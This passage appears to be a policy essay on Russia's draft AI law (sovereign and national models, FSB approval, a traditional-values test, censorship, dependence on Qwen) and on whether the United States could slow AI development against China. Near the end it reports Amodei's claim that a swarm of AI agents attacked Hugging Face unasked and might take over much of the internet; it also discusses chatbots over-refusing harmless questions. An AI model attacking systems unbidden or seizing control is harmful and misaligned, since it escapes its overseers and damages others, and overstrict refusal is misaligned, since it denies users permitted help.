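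The rules for national models have loosened. In August the government's criteria required developers to own exclusive rights to the model's architecture and source code. CNews reports that one industry manager told Kommersant this would immediately exclude about 90% of Russian companies making AI products, because most build on open-source models. The November drafts require only that the developer control the model's essential characteristics and be free to retrain it, conditions that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can usually meet.

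Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software company InfoWatch and lobbies for the Russian IT industry, says the law will cement the monopoly of Sber and Yandex. She isn't a neutral observer, but the manager who gave the 90% estimate also expected only the largest technology groups to qualify.

Developers with either status will get priority for state support and access to government data, except personal data and secrets. They may also train on copyrighted works if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible. A separate bill might make it harder to raise foreign money by classifying AI as a strategic activity in which foreign investors need government approval. The law firm Firm.One warns that the bill could also cover companies that merely use AI in their products.

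### The approval process and the FSB

Under the November drafts, a developer first tests its own model. It then applies to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and gives the institute a description of the model and unlimited access to it. If the institute's opinion is favourable, the Ministry of Digital Development checks the documents and asks the "security bodies" to agree. A government commission makes the final decision, and the ministry enters the model in a public register, according to Interfax.

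The security services therefore have a say over each application. The trade publication Sostav reports that the ministry has also been preparing the test with the FSB and FSTEC, the agency responsible for technical information security. In September, Bloomberg wrote that the FSB increasingly shapes the Kremlin's AI policy, with control and security taking priority over economic development (Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026) has a summary in Russian). The law fits that description only partly, because it gives the security bodies a role in granting a status that developers don't need in order to train and sell models.

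The ministry estimates that developers will spend a total of 498 million roubles (about $6 million) on the procedure over six years. It counts 1,490 companies that the rules could affect, an average of about $4,000 each. Both figures are rough, since few of those companies have a large model to submit. The compute for a serious training run costs far more than the procedure.

### A test of traditional values

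The values come from a 2022 presidential decree. CNews quotes the list, which includes human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, strong families, collectivism and "the priority of the spiritual over the material". The institute would ask a model test questions and compare its replies with reference answers, partly by using other AI models as judges. Earlier plans also included prompt injection, in which testers word a request to get around the model's restrictions.

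Alexei Borshchov, who designs AI projects for a Russian software group, told Vedomosti that categories such as collectivism can't be translated directly into technical requirements for a model. He thought the authorities could standardise only the test's procedure, such as the set of provocative questions and the format of the report. Dmitry Galantsev, a lawyer, worried that vague criteria would let officials apply the test selectively.

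The draft says the institute should publish the test tasks and update them no more than once a year, according to the independent channel TV Rain. A developer could train its model to do well on those tasks, and a pass would then be weak evidence of how the model answers its users.

Putin justified such a test in November by arguing that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly suggests those values to its users. His argument applies to Chinese models as much as to American ones, but models containing Chinese weights can qualify for the national status.

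### Where Russian models may become compulsory

The law lets the government decide when an organisation must use a sovereign or national model. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said in October that companies could otherwise choose for themselves, but the government would set limits for critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas, the news agency Prime reported. A draft resolution listed areas including taxation, customs, budgeting, education, health care and public services. The ministry told Kommersant that officials still disagreed about parts of the list.

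Another draft would favour sovereign models over national ones. In several of these areas, a customer would have to choose a sovereign model if it cost up to 50% more than a national one, according to an opinion column in Vedomosti. A hospital that could get a national model for 10 million roubles would have to buy a sovereign one priced at up to 15 million. Sber would gain most if its GigaChat became the only sovereign model on the market.

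The transition will be slow. Organisations that already use other models on 1 March 2027 may keep them until 1 September 2032 if they process and store the data in Russia (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). A ministry that installs Qwen on a Russian server this winter could run it for another five and a half years.

### What censorship does to the chatbots

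Russian developers censored their chatbots before the AI law existed. Mironenko writes that Russian chatbots in general, which would include Yandex's Alice, can't discuss subjects such as the war, LGBT rights or criticism of Putin. His only example of the damage is Sber's GigaChat, which he says is "simply unusable" because Sber's separate censorship model is so strict.

That judgement is harsh, and he doesn't attribute it to anyone. People do use GigaChat. But a company has a reason to make the filter too strict, because refusing a harmless question about military history only annoys the user, while if the bot criticises the president, the company may have to answer to the security services. China's standards try to limit this by failing a chatbot that refuses more than 5% of permitted questions. TV Rain and Kommersant mention no such limit in their accounts of the Russian draft.

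### Chinese models in Russian clouds

Russian businesses have been turning to Chinese models in large numbers. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) relays figures that cloud companies gave to Kommersant in August. Customers of MTS, a telecoms company, used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. Their monthly use had therefore risen more than twentyfold. Qwen was the most popular, followed by GLM, from Z.ai, and Kimi, from Moonshot. (The figures for these three add up to 434 billion tokens, so at least one of the numbers is slightly off.)

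Yandex, one of Russia's two leading AI developers, also offers foreign models on its platform for businesses. Qwen accounted for 21.2% of the tokens used there, DeepSeek for 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models for 7.5%. If these are shares of all use, the three foreign families together accounted for 42% of the tokens customers bought on the platform.

The attraction is that these models are cheap and can run on servers inside Russia. Running them also takes little hardware. If all of MTS's tokens had come from a model like DeepSeek-V3, at two operations for each of the 37 billion parameters it uses per token, they would have required

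2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is less than 1% of what DeepSeek spent on training V3. (The estimate leaves out the work of reading customers' prompts.)

Open-weight models give Russia some protection from a sudden loss of access, though Anton Frolov of Sber has argued that only a sovereign model can do so. Alibaba can't take back a model that MTS has already downloaded, but it could keep its next one private, and the Russian copy would then slowly fall behind.

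### Russian models with Chinese weights

Sergei Boyarsky, head of the Russian parliament's committee on information policy, said when presenting the AI bill that China, the United States and Russia were the three countries in the AI race. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) contrasts this claim with tests by the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, which found that four of the five Russian models it examined were built on Qwen.

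| Russian model | Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Alice AI | Yandex | Qwen3-235B |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B |
| Cotype | MTS | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| BerryLM | Wildberries, an online retailer | Qwen, version not given |
| GigaChat | Sber | Own weights, with a design "inspired" by DeepSeek-V3 |

Yandex states in its documentation that it started training Alice AI from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen instead of random numbers, which cut the training time by an order of magnitude. Yandex then ran a full training cycle of its own, so Alice AI is more than Qwen with a new name. But Yandex trained YaLM-100B from scratch in 2022, and its flagship now depends on a Chinese company for the most expensive part of the work. Alice AI looks like a good candidate for national status, but it could hardly qualify as sovereign, because Yandex would have to reproduce Alibaba's training run as well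 as its own.

GigaChat comes much closer to the sovereign definition. Sber published the weights of its largest version, GigaChat 3 Ultra, in November 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch. Ultra has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion of them for each token, nearly the same as DeepSeek-V3. To reach the GPT-4 class, Sber would have had to train Ultra on about 46 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. That seems unlikely given Sber's known hardware.

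There is little outside evidence on the quality of Russian models, and it is unfavourable. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat couldn't solve some fairly basic tasks, though a newspaper's trial is too small to rank models. Russian models also place low in the Russian-language Arena ranking, which is based on many more judgements. Valery Babushkin, who wrote a textbook on designing machine learning systems, told The Bell that Russia was about a generation and a half behind and that high interest rates would make matters worse.

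Sber's greater independence doesn't seem to have produced a better model. Starting from Qwen lets Yandex use its scarce computing power for Russian text and its own products, which is probably the more sensible choice for most customers.

### What Russia can do without a frontier model

Russia's military uses of AI mostly don't need a large language model. Of the 106 Russian companies and institutions in a study by the think tank Kontur, 34 develop AI for drones, ground robots and other weapons. Kontur finds that Russia puts little effort into basic research and concentrates on practical uses, especially drones, battlefield command, and oil and gas. Kontur wants tighter sanctions, which gives it a reason to stress the threat, but it also openly reports what Russia has failed to achieve.

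Drones most often use AI to navigate without GPS and to recognise people and vehicles. Ukrainian jamming can cut a drone's satellite signal, so the software locates the drone by comparing the camera's images with stored images of the terrain. Near the target, a second program looks for shapes it has learned from labelled pictures, such as a truck or a gun. Once locked on, it can steer the drone for the last stretch even if the operator has lost the radio link. Kontur lists such target recognition or terminal guidance in several Russian drones, including the Lancet, the V2U and newer versions of the Geran.

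A network that recognises vehicles may have only tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 and far below the 1 billion in the new law. The network has to be small to run on a chip inside the drone, and a small team can train it on a few GPUs. Good pictures matter more than computing power, and the war supplies them. According to Bloomberg, the Russian army's unique battlefield data could improve its weapons but won't solve the shortage of chips.

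Kontur identifies no fully autonomous Russian drones. Units of the state defence company Rostec are working on swarms of drones that coordinate with each other, but Kontur has found no example of their practical use so far.

Surveillance also relies on small, specialised models. Facial recognition systems from NtechLab cover most Russian regions, and Rostec owns 12.5% of the company, according to Gateway House's *The Kremlin*. Officially, cities use facial recognition cameras to fight crime, but security agencies also use them to track men of conscription age, according to Kontur. AI Atlas' *Russia’s AI integration in criminal justice*, an Oxford University survey, lists NtechLab's technology among ten tools that police, prosecutors or courts use, and reports that training is not compulsory for the people who operate them.

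Russia can use foreign open-weight models for propaganda, since they already write fluently in many languages. A better model might produce more persuasive text, but low cost matters more for a campaign that needs thousands of short posts.

A frontier model would make more difference in cyber operations. An ordinary open-weight model can write a convincing phishing email, but finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software and turning it into a working attack takes a long series of correct steps in unfamiliar code. The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 found it well behind the newest American models at this kind of work, and Kimi is one of the families that Russian companies now rely on. Russia's experienced hackers can make up for some of the gap. Its banks and power companies, however, may have to defend their networks with weaker models than their attackers use.

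## Did the lack of capable rivals mean the United States could afford to slow down?

In 2023 the United States could regulate its AI companies without losing its lead. It could probably have paused for six months and still kept its lead, because the best Chinese developers were about two years behind and no other country was close to overtaking it. By late 2026 its lead over China had shrunk to about six months, so a six-month pause would have put it at risk. But Chinese developers would probably have slowed down too, because they learn a great deal from new American models.

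### What Altman and Schmidt said

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Peter Welch asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what dangers a new AI agency might bring. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman said one was that it could slow American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress". Another was that it could burden start-ups and open-source developers with rules that only a large company could handle.

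Altman still supported regulation. Earlier in the hearing he had asked for an agency to license the most capable models, along with safety tests before release and independent audits. He said a threshold of training compute would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but he would have preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. When Welch compared the licence to one for a nuclear reactor, Altman called it "a great analogy".

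Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a national commission on AI, was more worried about the rules. In 2021 he claimed that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". He told the think tank CEPA that China had caught up technologically, though he placed it close behind the West in AI research. He also said it was dangerous to lead with regulation, mainly criticizing a European proposal to keep AI out of critical infrastructure unless it could explain itself.

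In April 2023 Schmidt opposed a six-month pause, saying it would "simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023), but he wanted everyone to meet quickly and discuss guardrails. A month later he said he would rather have the leading companies agree not to race to the bottom than have the government write rules too early (Fortune, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, 2023).

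Technology companies had used this argument before. Mark Zuckerberg warned Congress around 2018 that breaking up Facebook would strengthen its Chinese competitors, and *Regulate or Compete?* finds the same worry in debates about privacy law. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, was still making the argument in 2025. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The people making the argument often stood to gain from it, which is a reason to check their claims about China but doesn't make those claims wrong.

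### The reply in Foreign Affairs

The fullest reply came in June 2023 from Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an article for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Helen Toner worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Xiao and Ding had just published their survey of 26 Chinese models. The argument comes down to five premises, though the article leaves the last one mostly implicit:

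1. Chinese language models are years behind American ones.
2. Chinese developers rely on foreign research, so they would slow down if developers elsewhere did.
3. They also rely on American chips.
4. The Chinese government already restricts its developers more than the US government restricts American ones.
5. Well-designed regulation would cost American developers much less time than their lead.

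If all five claims are true, the United States can regulate AI without losing its lead to China. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued for regulation but did not propose a pause.

The claim that China was years behind was roughly right in 2023. Toner, Xiao and Ding put the gap at two or three years, perhaps more, based on conversations with Chinese researchers. In an *Asterisk* interview the same month, Ding put it at one and a half to two years. By 2026 the claim was badly out of date, as outside tests showed a gap of about six and a half months. The three had allowed that Chinese AI might "turn a corner", but they told Americans not to fear an imminent surge.

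The claim about research has held up better. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the same image and estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American laboratories so closely. They learn by training on American models' answers, copying methods that others have already shown to work, and reading what American researchers publish. They also learn through espionage and from gossip at San Francisco parties.

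These figures are based partly on the Institute for Progress's 13-month estimate, which is uncertain. Chinese developers also have more ideas of their own than they did in 2023, as DeepSeek's model designs show. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more of them are staying there to work.

Chinese developers also still rely on American chips. According to The Decoder, an analysis cited by Anthropic forecasts that Huawei's total computing capacity will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But this reliance didn't keep Chinese models years behind. Toner, Xiao and Ding themselves pointed out that Chinese groups could legally rent American chips, and this remained legal until November 2026.

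Their evidence on China's rules soon went out of date. They warned about a draft rule on the truthfulness of training data, but the government softened it a month later, as Ding had predicted in his interview. He also expected the political controls to last, and they did. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's chatbots couldn't even count to ten, because eight and nine would recall the Tiananmen protests of 1989. But these controls mainly delayed public chatbots, and there is little sign that they slowed training.

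The claim that China's rules held back its developers is also hard to reconcile with the claim that American rules would do little to slow American ones. If regulation slows developers a lot, American rules would slow American developers too. If it slows them only slightly, China's rules are no reason to expect China to stay behind. Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that China's rules were unusually heavy-handed and American ones needn't be.

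Chinese developers closed most of the gap while meeting regulatory demands that American companies have never faced, which supports the view that regulation slows development only slightly. Licences and safety tests would probably have taken away only a small part of the American companies' two-year lead. There is no direct evidence of this, because Congress never created the agency that Altman had asked for.

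### How much room does a six-month lead leave?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion from the smaller gap, saying "every month counts". His objection would be strong if each month of American restraint brought China a month closer, but how much China catches up depends on what American companies give up.

Suppose they gave up some of their computing power. The Institute for Progress assumes that the combined effect of more chips and better methods grows about 13-fold a year. If a company keeps a fraction f of its computing power and then continues to grow at the same rate, it falls behind its old path by

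12 × ln(1/f) ÷ ln(13) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Computing power given up | Time lost if growth is 13-fold a year | Time lost if growth is 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.3 months | 2.5 months |
| Half | 3.2 months | 6 months |
| Three quarters | 6.5 months | 12 months |

Under the faster assumption, American companies could give up half their computing power and keep about half their lead. The same cut would eliminate nearly all of their lead under the slower assumption. Both columns are based on Chinese developers carrying on as before, so they leave out the slipstream effect. ChinaTalk expects such limits to reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

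Companies could also keep training at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk supposes that Chinese developers gain about six months by following American ones. If every American model came out six months later, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from each one, and the real gap might stay the same or even widen.

Delays would still narrow the gap between the models that customers can buy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators in 2025 that the outcome of the race would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted, according to Tech Policy Press. By that standard, a late release sets a company back even if it has something better in its laboratory. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

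Chinese developers' dependence on American advances makes a short pause less risky for the United States, but a long one would still be unsafe. If American progress stopped altogether, Chinese developers could keep improving by using what they had already learned and the chips they already had, even after they drew level, though progress would then be harder.

Any decision also depends on an estimate of the gap, and Americans have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. During the Cold War, US officials made policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed. Toner, Xiao and Ding cited these errors to warn against exaggerating China's strength. Eighteen months after they wrote, DeepSeek surprised many Americans, and commentators then wrongly said that China had caught up.

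The United States could run safety tests for a few weeks and stay ahead of China whether its lead was six months or two years, but a year-long pause would use up the shorter lead. A government unsure of the size of its lead could start with a small slowdown and reverse it if China got too close. It would need to notice this in time, and a Chinese company could hide its best model for a while.

### The debate of 2026

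Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reopened the question in September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees in the industry.

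Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that none of this meant halting training.

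Amodei thought there was a limit to how much the United States could slow down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports his view that if American companies gave up more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious security risk. He therefore wanted tighter limits on chip sales, chipmaking machines and remote access, which he thought could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Toner, Xiao and Ding had treated China's lag as a fact that left room for regulation, whereas Amodei wanted the government to lengthen the lag so that the United States would have room to slow down. Weaker Chinese competitors would also be good for the business of his company, Anthropic.

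In 2026 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This was his second change of position. He had supported restraint in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", Tech Brew (2025) reported, and Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time". The size of the lead can't explain his changes of mind, because it was large in 2023 and small in 2026. In 2025 he was speaking to a Congress that had new leadership and mostly wanted to hear about beating China, and by 2026 the dangers were easier to see.

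Trump refused to slow AI development. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", and later that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

The Chinese reaction was hostile too. The state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A policy adviser wrote in a letter to Singapore's Straits Times that Amodei could hardly expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger" (*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, 2026). But politer wording would probably not have helped much, since Amodei was also asking Washington to cut off more of China's chip supply.

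Another objection to a pause is that it could change what the Chinese government wants. It might see an opening and spend more, or let its companies buy all the Nvidia chips they could get. It might also feel confident enough to tighten control over its own developers, as Singer and Sheehan's theory of policy cycles would suggest. No country has ever paused, so it is safest not to assume that Chinese developers would carry on exactly as before.

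### Regulation, a pause or an agreement

People on both sides often use "slowing down" to mean any of three policies. Evidence that China is behind supports some of them much better than others.

| Policy | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Licences, safety tests and audits | The rules cost American developers less time than their lead |
| Unilateral pause | The six-month pause proposed in 2023 | China is further behind than the pause is long, or would slow down too; the extra time is useful |
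| Agreed slowdown | Limits that the US and Chinese governments both accept | Both governments want it, and each can check on the other |

Ordinary regulation requires the smallest American lead. It doesn't depend on China being years behind, so the case for it still held as the gap shrank. *Regulate or Compete?* goes further and argues that the American lead and the risks of AI were both large enough to justify guardrails, even if those guardrails held back innovation.

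The case for a unilateral pause depends much more on China's weakness. In 2023, Chinese developers would still have been roughly 18 months behind after a six-month American pause, even if they hadn't slowed down. Abu Dhabi, the next closest, trained its best model that year with a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Schmidt was right that a pause would benefit China, but it wouldn't have given China the lead. In 2026, the same pause would have been a gamble, because its outcome would have depended on how much Chinese developers rely on American ones and whether Washington could enforce its chip controls.

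The lack of capable rivals was not in itself a reason to pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that by 2026, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He isn't a neutral judge, since a pause in 2023 would have stopped his own company's work too. A pause might still have helped Congress, which hadn't decided who should regulate AI, what outside auditors should do, or who should pay when things went wrong.

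The United States and China could agree to slow down even if China weren't behind. China's lag may make an agreement harder, since freezing both countries' progress would leave China in second place. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He asks what a lead in AI is supposed to achieve, and how China would react if the Americans gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

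Verification is the main difficulty. Amodei thinks an agreement must either come with strong checks or be so limited that cheating wouldn't give the cheater a decisive military advantage. He lists agreements the two governments could make, in rough order of difficulty: banning a few dangerous uses of AI, testing models for the most serious risks, setting up a global standards body, or limiting how quickly AI systems improve themselves. He considers a broad limit on the pace of development much harder, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous.

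Continuations, a blog that favours an agreement, replies that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other either. It argues that even a crude deal would cause a significant delay, because AI that improves itself needs huge amounts of extra computing capacity. Large data centres are at least easier to find than software. But the Soviet comparison is limited, because inspectors could count missiles, whereas a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

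The two governments have started with smaller steps that don't require either country to slow down. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, and that another exchange was due by November. In mid-November the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to principles for American legislation, which doesn't need China's consent.
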